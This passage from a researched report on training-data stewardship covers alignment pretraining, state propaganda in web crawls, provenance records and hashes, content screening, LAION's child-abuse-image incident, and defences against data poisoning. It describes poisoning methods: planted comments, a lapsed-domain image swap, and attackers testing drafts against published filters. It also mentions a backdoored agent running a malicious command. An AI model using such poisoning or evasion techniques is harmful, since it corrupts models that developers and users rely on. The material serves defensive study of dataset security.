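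Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation. Their safety training also mostly covered other risks, such as toxic language, so training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed more of the gap.

An outside attacker is unlikely to use this method because it requires so much text. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, some 13,000 times the amount in the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. A developer can easily add that much. Most of the benefit remained when the team added only 500 million tokens at the end of training.

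### State media in web data

Governments already produce text on this scale and publish it free of charge. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset built from web crawls, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

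Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had been copied elsewhere, so a steward who blocked those sites would miss most of the text.

The researchers tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate versions on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, and random Chinese web pages. All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The slant remained after standard English fine-tuning.

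The evidence on commercial models is less direct. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, models answered more favourably about the government in the local language where the press was less free. Other things could explain this, since people who write in a country's language may think better of its government. But Waight and colleagues got commercial models to complete distinctive phrases from the state articles, so the text was very probably in their training data.

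FineWeb has a similar problem. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, counting independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. Among the English state media articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

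State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%, calculated by multiplying those totals by the controlled outlets' share of state media. The much larger change was that the independent outlets nearly disappeared, mainly because they began to block crawlers.

Smaller languages are more exposed to state media, which supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. More than half of those pages come from controlled outlets.

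### Propaganda that arrives through search

A chatbot can also pick up propaganda when it searches the web to answer a question. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles to read, then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model had read, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Accuracy fell in 8 of 16 set-ups and rose in 2. Wikipedia articles raised accuracy in 7 of 8 set-ups, but the researchers also took the correct answers from Wikipedia, which favours Wikipedia in the comparison.

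Text that reaches a model through training calls for a different remedy than text it finds by search. The effects of training remain after the website is gone, whereas text found by search affects only the current answer. A dataset's steward has no control over search, but the company that runs it can block the site the same day.

A network of propaganda sites may influence a chatbot through both its training data and its search results. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built to serve European languages more evenly, reports that the Russian state spreads propaganda across the web in dozens of languages. If a chatbot repeats a claim from such a site with search switched on, that alone doesn't show whether the claim was in its training data. An investigator would have to ask again with search switched off.

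### Whose values should a shared dataset serve?

Developers disagree about which content distorts a model. Tilde's team filtered its Russian text by source and topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects, leaving mostly the state's position on the web. Chinese rules, by contrast, require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Both kinds of developer can download FineWeb, and a third might want the propaganda left in to train a tool that detects it, so no single set of deletions would suit all of them.

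A steward could limit itself to removing covert manipulation, such as comments planted by fake accounts. Developers with opposed politics could accept this rule because it depends only on how the text got into the data. But it would leave a lot untouched, including state newspapers, which publish openly, and gloomy fiction about AI, whose writers aren't manipulating anyone. Waight and colleagues note that the influence they describe resembles data poisoning but doesn't require intent. Covert manipulation is also hard to separate from open propaganda, because the same scripted article is open propaganda on a government app but looks like independent opinion when a blog copies it without naming the source.

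Another option is to label data extensively and delete little of it. Li and colleagues' dataset marks each media outlet with one of seven levels of state control, so a developer can drop, keep or study the state-controlled ones.

Labels leave part of the dispute in place, because somebody has to assign them. In 2025, the monitoring project that produced these labels reclassified the US government's broadcasting agency, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. That changed the label on 58% of the American state media pages in English. The labels are also assigned to websites, so an article copied to another site doesn't keep its label. A small developer with no time to study seven categories will probably use the steward's default, which leaves much of the choice with the steward.

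The most ambitious option is to curate the dataset towards values that a community has agreed on. Work on alignment pretraining suggests that this could be effective, but Tice and colleagues leave open which values to aim for and warn that bad actors could use the same technique. The option is most plausible where the community is easy to identify, such as the speakers of one language or the members of one profession. It is less plausible for FineWeb, whose users have little in common.

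Removing controlled outlets from the Uyghur data would delete about a tenth of the dataset's Uyghur text. Uyghur speakers might reasonably disagree about whether a cleaner model is worth the loss of fluency.

### Is screening for values censorship?

Critics of value screening can point out that a shared dataset gives its steward unusual reach. Deleting a view from a popular dataset makes it rarer in many models at once, and their users have no way of noticing, whereas a view that one newspaper declines to print may still appear in others. A government could also pressure the steward, and terms such as "propaganda" are easy to abuse. Waight and colleagues avoid that word partly because people use it to attack media they oppose.

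The usual reply is that every filter already reflects choices about whether to remove adult sites, what counts as good writing, and which languages to keep. Leaving the data alone also has political effects. Independent broadcasters, for example, have nearly disappeared from FineWeb. Nobody chose that outcome, but developers who train on FineWeb still get data with very little from those broadcasters.

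The reply is right that no neutral dataset exists, but that doesn't make all filters equally acceptable. A rule against pages full of symbols may happen to remove some political views, which its makers can correct when someone points it out, but a rule against a political view removes it by design. The argument better supports openness. A steward should publish its rules and keep what it removes available in a separate file, so that others can check and reverse its choices.

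Developers may also need to delete less text than the parties to the dispute assume. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding 1% of well-chosen text had a larger effect than removing 9%. Each developer could add such text at the end of pretraining without asking the steward. The result concerns how an AI behaves in a crisis, and nobody has shown that it extends to political slant. If it does, the added text may have to be in the same language as the answers it is meant to change, since Llama 2's Chinese answers were still slanted after English fine-tuning.

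## Recording where data came from

A steward can delete planted comments or label articles from state-controlled newspapers only if someone knows where each piece of text came from. Provenance is the record of an item's origin and everything people and programs have done to it since.

### What goes into the record

Suppose a crawler saves a blog post about beekeeping, and the post later ends up in a filtered training set. A full record would grow like this:

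1. The crawler notes the page's address.
2. It notes the date and time, because the page may look different a week later.
3. A person or a program notes the licence, meaning the terms on which the blogger lets others copy the text.
4. The steward adds the contributors, here the blogger and the organisation that ran the crawler.
5. For each program that alters the text or decides whether to keep it, the steward adds the program's version and settings.
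6. Anyone who builds a new dataset from this one names the parent dataset, down to the exact version.

Public datasets usually record only part of this information. FineWeb gives each page's address and crawl date but not its author. Outsiders can trace the scientific papers in Dolma 3 back through Proof-Pile-2 to RedPajama only because the developers recorded where they got them.

### Hashes and signatures

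A written record is easy to falsify, and a file can change after someone has described it. Cryptography offers two remedies.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a steward publishes a file's hash, anyone who later downloads the file can recalculate the hash and compare the two to check that the file hasn't changed.

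Publishing a hash doesn't help if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash, so stewards also need digital signatures. The signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key. Software calculates the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

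A manifest lists a dataset's files or addresses with a hash for each. One signature on the manifest protects the whole dataset, because changing a file changes its hash, and changing a listed hash invalidates the signature.

A filtered dataset has a different hash from its parent, and comparing the two hashes doesn't show that the datasets are related. The record therefore needs both hashes and the program that did the filtering. If the program gives the same result every time, anyone who doubts the record can rerun it on the parent and check whether the result's hash matches. This takes a lot of computation for trillions of tokens, but checking a few randomly chosen files would catch careless or widespread changes.

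### A picture that no longer matches

In March, a steward adds a photo at example.org/dog.jpg to an image dataset. The manifest lists the photo's address, caption and hash, which begins 7d1e40. In June, the domain registration lapses, and an attacker buys the domain and puts a different picture at the same address. In September, a developer downloads the dataset. The download tool fetches the picture, calculates a hash that begins c209b3, and discards the picture because its hash doesn't match the one in the manifest.

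The tool would also discard the photo if its owner had only resized it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which described this attack, measured how many usable images would be lost this way, using a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images that a developer could still download. Most of the changes were probably innocent, since websites routinely crop and recompress pictures.

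A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of these images. But Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

The steward also has to calculate the hashes before anyone tampers with the data. Someone who adds hashes to an old list of addresses may be vouching for pictures that an attacker swapped in years ago.

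The hash check only works if someone runs it. Two of the face datasets the team examined already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The stewards of LAION-400M and several other datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the tool that most people use to download such collections.

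### Four kinds of tool

| Tool | What it records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers about why and how people made the dataset, what it contains and who maintains it | Human readers, if anyone |
| Machine-readable metadata | Standard fields such as creator, licence, files, hashes and parent datasets | Software can check the format and the hashes, but not whether the other entries are true |
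| Signed manifest | The hash of every file, and who signed the list | Software, at download or before training |
| Output tracing | Passages in the training data that match a model's answer | Whoever reads the matches |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet that answers a standard set of questions. Datasheets suit a person deciding whether to use one dataset, but Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that they are harder to use for a developer who combines hundreds. They built software that writes a structured summary for each dataset, so that a developer who merges datasets can merge the summaries too.

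Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts such information into a file that programs can read. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have one. Version 1.1, from January 2026, added a standard way to record provenance. In one example from the *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026), the entry for a data file lists the web crawl that produced it, the time the crawl ended, and the Common Crawl Foundation as the contributor. In another, the entry for a dataset of deliberately damaged pictures lists the image collection ImageNet as its parent. An entry can also cover a single label on a single picture and identify the person who assigned it.

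The specification requires a name, a creator and a licence, but only recommends the provenance fields. Hashes are also optional, and the specification advises against them for files that are still changing, because an outdated hash would trigger errors. Its opening example lists two "sha256" values that are 32 characters long, half the proper length. A program that checked the files against these values would reject them, but a person skimming the page would probably not notice the mistake.

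*Croissant Baker* (2026), which describes a tool for writing these files, makes the realistic suggestion of comparing a dataset with its Croissant file before training to catch files that have changed. Programs can also read usage limits in the Croissant file, such as "non-commercial use only", which is why the MLCommons announcement calls the format "an active enforcer of data governance". But nothing stops someone from ignoring a limit or publishing a copy of the dataset without the Croissant file.

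### What audits of the records found

The licence is the easiest part of the record to audit because it is usually a short standard label, and a wrong one can lead to a lawsuit. If people get this field wrong, there is little reason to expect the other fields to be more accurate.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets to their original papers and repositories. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, which host or catalogue datasets, listed no licence for 72%, 69% and 70% of these datasets, respectively. By reading the original documents, the reviewers found a licence for all but 31%.

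Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' entries were too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of the datasets. Those figures include datasets whose restrictive licence the site left out. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 of the datasets, and for 288 of those, about half, the listed licence allowed more than the reviewers could confirm. It seems that people had often applied the licence for a project's code to the data.

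Newer audits follow licences from datasets into models and then into applications. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked at datasets labelled with common permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as each copy includes the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, much the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) then traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. They found at least one item with no declared licence in 62.3% of the chains. Licences with real restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use, reached the application less than 7% of the time, while permissive ones did so 95.1% of the time. Permissive licences are the usual default for software, so a developer who never looked at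 the dataset's licence would often choose a matching one by accident. The high figure for permissive licences is therefore not evidence of careful record-keeping.

The same audit offers rare evidence of how far a fault in one dataset could spread. The researchers connected The Pile to 2,139 applications. Training datasets are disclosed for only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, so the true number of applications is probably much higher.

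For the rest of the record, the best evidence comes from *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), which checked 602 papers about datasets for the information in the 30 main Croissant fields. On average, a paper contained the information for 64% of the fields. Nearly all named the creator, but fewer than a quarter said when the data was collected. A steward who learns that attackers took over a website in March needs the collection dates to know whether the dataset's copy of the site was made before or after the takeover.

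These percentages are approximate. A language model read all the papers, and people checked its work on only 102 of them. Some details missing from the papers may be on the datasets' web pages.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires a Croissant file with every dataset submission. This should get more fields filled in, though not always correctly, because authors will be tempted to have a language model fill them in. The human reviewers in Arda's study judged 83.4% of the model's entries fully correct.

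### Advice from the security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on protecting AI data, together with the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) urges federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

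NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends keeping a signed log of every change to the data, in which people can add entries but not alter old ones. Whoever revises a file should sign the new version. Developers should check hashes when they download data and discard whatever fails. They should check the database's certificate again before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop training and look for the change.

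Keeping these records takes work. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose similar logs for dangerous biological data and note that organisations often resist them as an administrative burden.

The guidance also advises sites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker can time a false edit to land just before a snapshot. The site can copy its articles in random order, or hold a snapshot back while volunteers review recent edits. Unlike a hash, these measures can keep poisoned text out of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimated that on the English Wikipedia, holding the snapshot back for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

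The advice for web crawls is much thinner, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. That may work for a captioned picture, but a lot of good writing appears on only one page, and dataset makers delete repeated text anyway. The test would also let through much of the Chinese state news that Waight and colleagues found, because so many other sites had copied it. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data themselves to avoid it until a better system of trust exists.

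The guidance recommends adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' 250-document result, published five months later, suggests that this does little against a simple backdoor.

### Why a poisoned page can have a perfect record

Suppose an attacker posts a poisoned comment on a respectable cooking site, and a crawler later saves the page. The record gives the correct address and date, the signature is valid, and the list of filters is accurate. The hash matches because the steward calculated it after the attacker had posted. A developer could check every entry, find no errors, and still train a model on the poisoned comment.

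Provenance can show that content has not changed since someone recorded it and, if the record is honest, where it came from, but not whether it is harmless. Similarly, the NSA guidance says that content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a picture or video about its origin and edits, provide context but don't establish that the content is true.

Policy writing sometimes overstates what provenance records can prove. Sackley's *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* responds to the 250-document result by calling for a shared UK framework for data provenance, which it describes as proving that training data is "clean, verified, and auditable". Hashes and signed logs can make data auditable and partly verify it, but they would not have stopped any of the 250 documents if an attacker had posted them on ordinary websites before the crawler arrived.

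Hashes and signatures would be much more useful against someone who tampers with a dataset after its release, because they protect only the finished files. If an intruder altered one team's copy of RedPajama, for example, anyone who compared it with the original manifest would see the difference.

### What the record is good for

Recording each page's address and crawl date makes it easier to find other poisoned pages once somebody has found one. An attacker who uses comment sections may spread 250 documents over hundreds of sites and vary the wording, so a search for one phrase would miss many of them. But the pages may share a commenting system or date from the same few weeks. The steward can use the recorded addresses and dates to find every page that fits the pattern and inspect only those.

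The record can also help identify the attacker, though usually only indirectly. FineWeb's entries identify a page but not the people who commented on it, so an investigator would have to take the address and date to the site's owner, who may no longer have the account details.

Provenance records also let a steward delete only the affected pages and keep the rest of the site. Links between parent and derived datasets show who else needs to delete those pages. Without such records, the cautious choice is to drop the entire source, which for a small language might remove a large part of the available text.

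### Starting from a model's answer

Sometimes the first sign of a problem is a strange answer from a model, and the investigator has to work back from the answer to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. It takes about four and a half seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with the answer.

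The tool is fast because it uses a prebuilt index. The index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matching passages, keeps those with the least common wording, and shows up to ten source documents for each, often with a link to the original web page.

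This should work well for some kinds of poisoning. If a backdoored agent runs a command that contains the address of a malicious program, the same address probably appears in the documents that taught it to do so. It would work badly if a model learned to prefer Boeing from thousands of differently worded comments. Even small changes cause trouble. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after variables in code snippets were renamed, OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival method on snippets of more than 15 tokens.

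A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The model might have given the same answer without it, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an explanation. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks documents by how well they support an answer, includes the same warning.

Developers can also build tracing into the model. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets and taught them to name the dataset behind an answer whenever the prompt contains a special marker. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. They could also refuse on command to answer questions related to a chosen dataset, which would let a developer block a suspect source while preparing a proper fix.

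However, the five datasets were easy to tell apart (one consisted of medical conversations, another of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge), and a small separate program trained to sort the answers did slightly better, at about 98%. The label also identifies only the dataset, so for an answer learned from a poisoned comment, it would presumably be the name of the whole web crawl.

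Outsiders cannot use either method on most commercial models. DebugLM requires the developer to add the labels during training, and OLMoTrace requires the complete training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that developers often conceal this data for business reasons.

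## Screening content before a dataset is released

A poisoned comment can have an accurate provenance record, so a steward also has to examine the content. Because a dataset can contain billions of documents, software has to do nearly all of this work.

### A screening pipeline, step by step

1. The steward sets source rules, such as a list of websites to block. These work best against value-distorting content and misuse, because a steward can often leave out a whole source. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, though Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that other researchers partly undid this by fine-tuning the model on 110 such viruses.
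2. Software deletes duplicates. This reduces the influence of propaganda that many sites have copied, and of poison that an attacker publishes as identical pages. It does little about comments, which appear under different articles. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step to their test, just as much planted text survived.
3. Classifiers score the remaining documents. A classifier is a model that sorts items, for instance by language, writing quality or sexual content, and the steward drops items on the wrong side of a chosen score. This is the main defence against value-distorting content from ordinary websites.
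4. Software compares items with trusted references, such as official copies of files or lists of hashes of known illegal images. This catches tampering and known illegal material, but nothing new.
5. People read a random sample. They can spot common faults of any kind and measure how often the filters make mistakes, but they will almost never see rare poison. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a sample of 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of containing even one.
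6. The steward quarantines new material, which means holding it back for some weeks before release. Website moderators then have time to delete planted comments, and the steward can drop whatever has disappeared from the live page. This helps against poisoning by short-lived edits and spam, but not against poison that nobody notices.

### What a 99% filter does to a billion documents

Suppose a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to create a simple backdoor in the experiments described earlier. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

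| Result | Calculation | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison caught | 250 × 0.99 | about 247 |
| Poison missed | 250 × 0.01 | 2 or 3 |
| Good documents discarded | 999,999,750 × 0.001 | about 1,000,000 |

This is a good tradeoff for training data because the steward loses only a thousandth of the dataset, and two or three poisoned documents are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the same experiments. LAION reasoned similarly about the filters for its image collections. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) accepted many false alarms because so many other images were available.

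The same filter would be useless for accusing anyone, because only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. A steward who banned or reported the author of every flagged document would nearly always punish an innocent person. Checking the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work. For even half of the accusations to be right, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one good document in four million.

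### If the attacker adapts

A filter with recall r misses a share 1 − r of poisoned documents, so an attacker who wants n of them in the dataset has to get n/(1 − r) to the filter. At 99% recall, that is 100 times as many as without the filter, or 25,000 documents instead of 250. An attacker who plants comments on random pages would need about 19 million attempts instead of the roughly 190,000 estimated earlier.

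This calculation assumes that the attacker keeps posting the same kind of text and lets the filter remove 99% of it. But if the steward has published the filter, the attacker can download it, generate 25,000 drafts, run the filter on them, and post only the 250 that pass. The extra drafts cost almost nothing to generate, and the attacker needs no more posts than if there were no filter. The attacker can also find one wording that passes and produce variations on it.

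Graf and colleagues point out that the makers of open datasets such as FineWeb share the tools they use to filter their data. In the team's own test, revising the planted comments hardly helped the attacker, because those filters scored whole pages. A filter that scored each comment separately would remove more poison at first, but it would also give an attacker much more useful feedback. Keeping the filter secret would make it harder for attackers to adapt, but outsiders could no longer check what it removes.

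### How LAION filtered its images

The best-documented screening failure involved illegal images rather than poisoned data. In 2022, LAION released LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion images with captions. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of it.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting captioned images from Common Crawl's archives and using CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each image matched its caption. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a picture and an accurate caption get similar embeddings. The team dropped pairs whose embeddings weren't similar enough, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

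LAION also used CLIP to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Schuhmann explained the method in a 2021 post about an earlier, smaller dataset, and LAION later cited that post as the description of its safeguards. The software compared each picture's embedding with those of category words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". If the two closest categories were both sexual, the picture was tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work), and if only one was, it was tagged "UNSURE". LAION then dropped pictures with either tag if the caption contained a word related to children. It also dropped pictures whose embeddings were closest to words related to children.

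In a hand check of 3,456 items from the smaller dataset, the NSFW tag correctly flagged 4 sexual images, missed 8 and wrongly flagged 73 other pictures. So it caught only a third of the sexual images, and about 95% of the pictures it flagged were not sexual. Schuhmann considered this acceptable because sexual images made up less than 1% of the dataset. But if the sample was typical, the tag missed nearly a million sexual images among 413 million items.

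For LAION-5B, the team built a better classifier, which scored each image from 0 to 1 and flagged 3% of the images as NSFW. The team left these in the dataset, with their scores, so users could decide whether to include them. The team warned that harmful images were likely to get past the filters and recommended the dataset for academic research only.

### What the Stanford Internet Observatory found

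According to an article copied in the AI Incident Database, someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face in August 2022. An engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had noticed the report, later tipped off David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms.

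Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several ways of finding illegal images. The researchers did not view any of them. Thiel explained the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team started with links that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be sexual. It sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
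2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view such material, so that they could confirm them.
3. It used the embeddings to find pictures similar in theme to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. It ran images that PhotoDNA had not matched through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, that can recognise images no list contains yet. The Canadian centre then checked those with the highest scores.
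5. It compared exact hashes from the dataset's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

The study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, so it could not examine some images that earlier developers had downloaded.

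LAION's sexual-content classifier had done fairly well, giving most of the illegal images the study identified scores close to 1, but the filters did not detect that the pictures showed children. Thiel thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model has hardly learned and a word that people who share such images avoid. He also said that LAION could have removed all known abuse images during collection if it had worked with a child-safety organisation, because such organisations already had lists of hashes of these images.

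### The withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out, and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings only that day, from a journalist, though the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion links. LAION had obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and further hashes from Thiel. It could compare these with its own data without opening any images, because it had already hashed LAION-5B's images in early 2023 to defend against the lapsed-domain attack described earlier. LAION removed 2,236 links as a result of the comparison.

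Thiel had pointed out that if only those links were removed, anyone could compare the old and new versions and get a list of links to illegal images. LAION therefore also removed every item with both an unsafe score above 0.95 and a suspicious caption, about 65 million items. That is about 29,000 links for every one that matched a hash, a much worse ratio than in the invented example. But it removed only 1.1% of the dataset, and it hid the dangerous links among millions of harmless ones. A stricter version leaves out 176 million items, including most of the sexual images.

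LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of suspect links, and many of them were probably dead by then. But this bound applies only to images that its partners already knew about, and exact hashes miss altered copies. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, and only 1,714 matched. If his team had calculated them from images it found through LAION-5B, as seems likely, exact matching missed almost half. Thiel guessed in the interview that the true number was two to five times what his team had found, though he called this a gut feeling. The cleaned dataset is free of known abuse images as of July 2024. This is a real improvement, but the dataset may still contain abuse images that were not known then.

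### Later finds

The data used to train screening tools can itself contain abuse material. In 2025 the Canadian centre found such material in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the centre knows or suspects to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one in 2.6 million for the links LAION removed, even though the centre looked only for material it already knew. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it or a classifier trained on it.

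Amazon found far more suspected material in data it had collected for its models. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that the company sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 and removed the material before training. Amazon's software compared the data with hashes of known abuse images, using a deliberately loose threshold that it says produced a high percentage of false positives, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much illegal material the data contained.

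A loose threshold suits a company that only wants to clean its data, since wrongly deleting a picture does it little harm, but it suits the police much less. Amazon's reports also contained almost no information about where the images came from, because the company had obtained the data from outside sources and lacked those details. NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports. Google and OpenAI also reported suspected material from their training data. Companies other than Amazon sent NCMEC only small numbers of AI-related reports, but those contained enough detail to pass on to investigators.

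The missing details also misled the public. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 contributed to a widespread belief that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated images.

Hash lists will always lag behind new images, so stewards also need classifiers that score the images themselves. OpenAI (2026) published documentation for one such classifier in November. Stewards also have to decide what to do with the scores, as LAION's experience shows.

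### Filters aimed at poison

Screening for poison is harder because nobody has a list of 16 million known poisoned documents, and an attacker can always write new ones.

Graf and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, three measures against planted comments. A developer could remove comments from a page or filter them separately from the article. It could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Or it could compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

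Removing comments would be the most effective of these measures against this attack, but it would also delete many honest discussions. Comparing crawls would keep more of them, but about a third of the pages in a typical recent crawl are new to the crawler and have no earlier copy to compare. An attacker could also get around the comparison by posting early and waiting.

Even a filter that an attacker can evade may be worth having if the evasion weakens the poison. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, some of the planted text looked like a chatbot transcript, with user and assistant labels that a simple rule could catch. The researchers also tried the same claims without labels, and both versions shifted the largest model's preference between two companies by 18 to 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, the labelled version still had an effect of 2.6 points, while the unlabelled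 version had essentially none. A version labelled only "Q" and "A" kept an effect of 2.2 points, so the rule would have to catch that as well. In the smallest model, the unlabelled version's effect lasted best, so forcing attackers to drop the labels may not always weaken the poison.

### What filters remove by mistake

A filter with a low overall false-positive rate can still have a high rate for some kinds of documents. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents includes two million in a minority dialect, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of those. The dialect loses 200,000 documents, but the overall rate can still be 0.1%, so a steward who looks only at that rate won't notice.

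Ordinary filters could easily make mistakes of this kind. Graf and colleagues note that developers often train quality classifiers to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia or seems educational. Conversations in dialect, interviews with elderly villagers and patients' accounts of an illness may score badly for reasons unrelated to harm. The language filter in Dolma 3 keeps a page only if its software estimates a probability above 65% that the page is in English, which could exclude people who mix English with another language. Rules that combine sexual content with words about children, like LAION's, could remove paediatric textbooks, court records and survivors' testimony if a steward applied them to text.

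Filters can also work less well in some languages than in others. A complaint on Hugging Face under the heading *Report* argued that LAION's filters were mostly built for English, so the multilingual part of LAION-5B probably contained more illegal images. Later hash matching doesn't support this. The Canadian centre's list matched 198 links per billion in the English part and 173 per billion in the multilingual part, and Thiel's hashes produced a larger gap in the same direction. But the lists may cover the English-speaking web better and so miss more of the illegal images elsewhere.

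A steward has to examine the documents a filter discards as well as those it keeps to find out what useful material is being lost. Reviewers could label a random sample of both by dialect, topic and type of source, then compare how often the filter removed documents from each group. If it removed too many medical or historical documents, the steward could exempt trusted journals and archives from the word rules. Exempting an entire website would be riskier, because an attacker might be able to post comments there.

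## How biobanks decide who may use their data

Screening can't stop people from misusing accurate data that belongs in a dataset, such as medical records. To prevent that, a steward has to control who gets the data and on what terms, which biobanks do through access review. The example below is UK Biobank's procedure as it stood before April 2026, when the biobank learned that someone had put its participants' data up for sale online.

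### One application to UK Biobank

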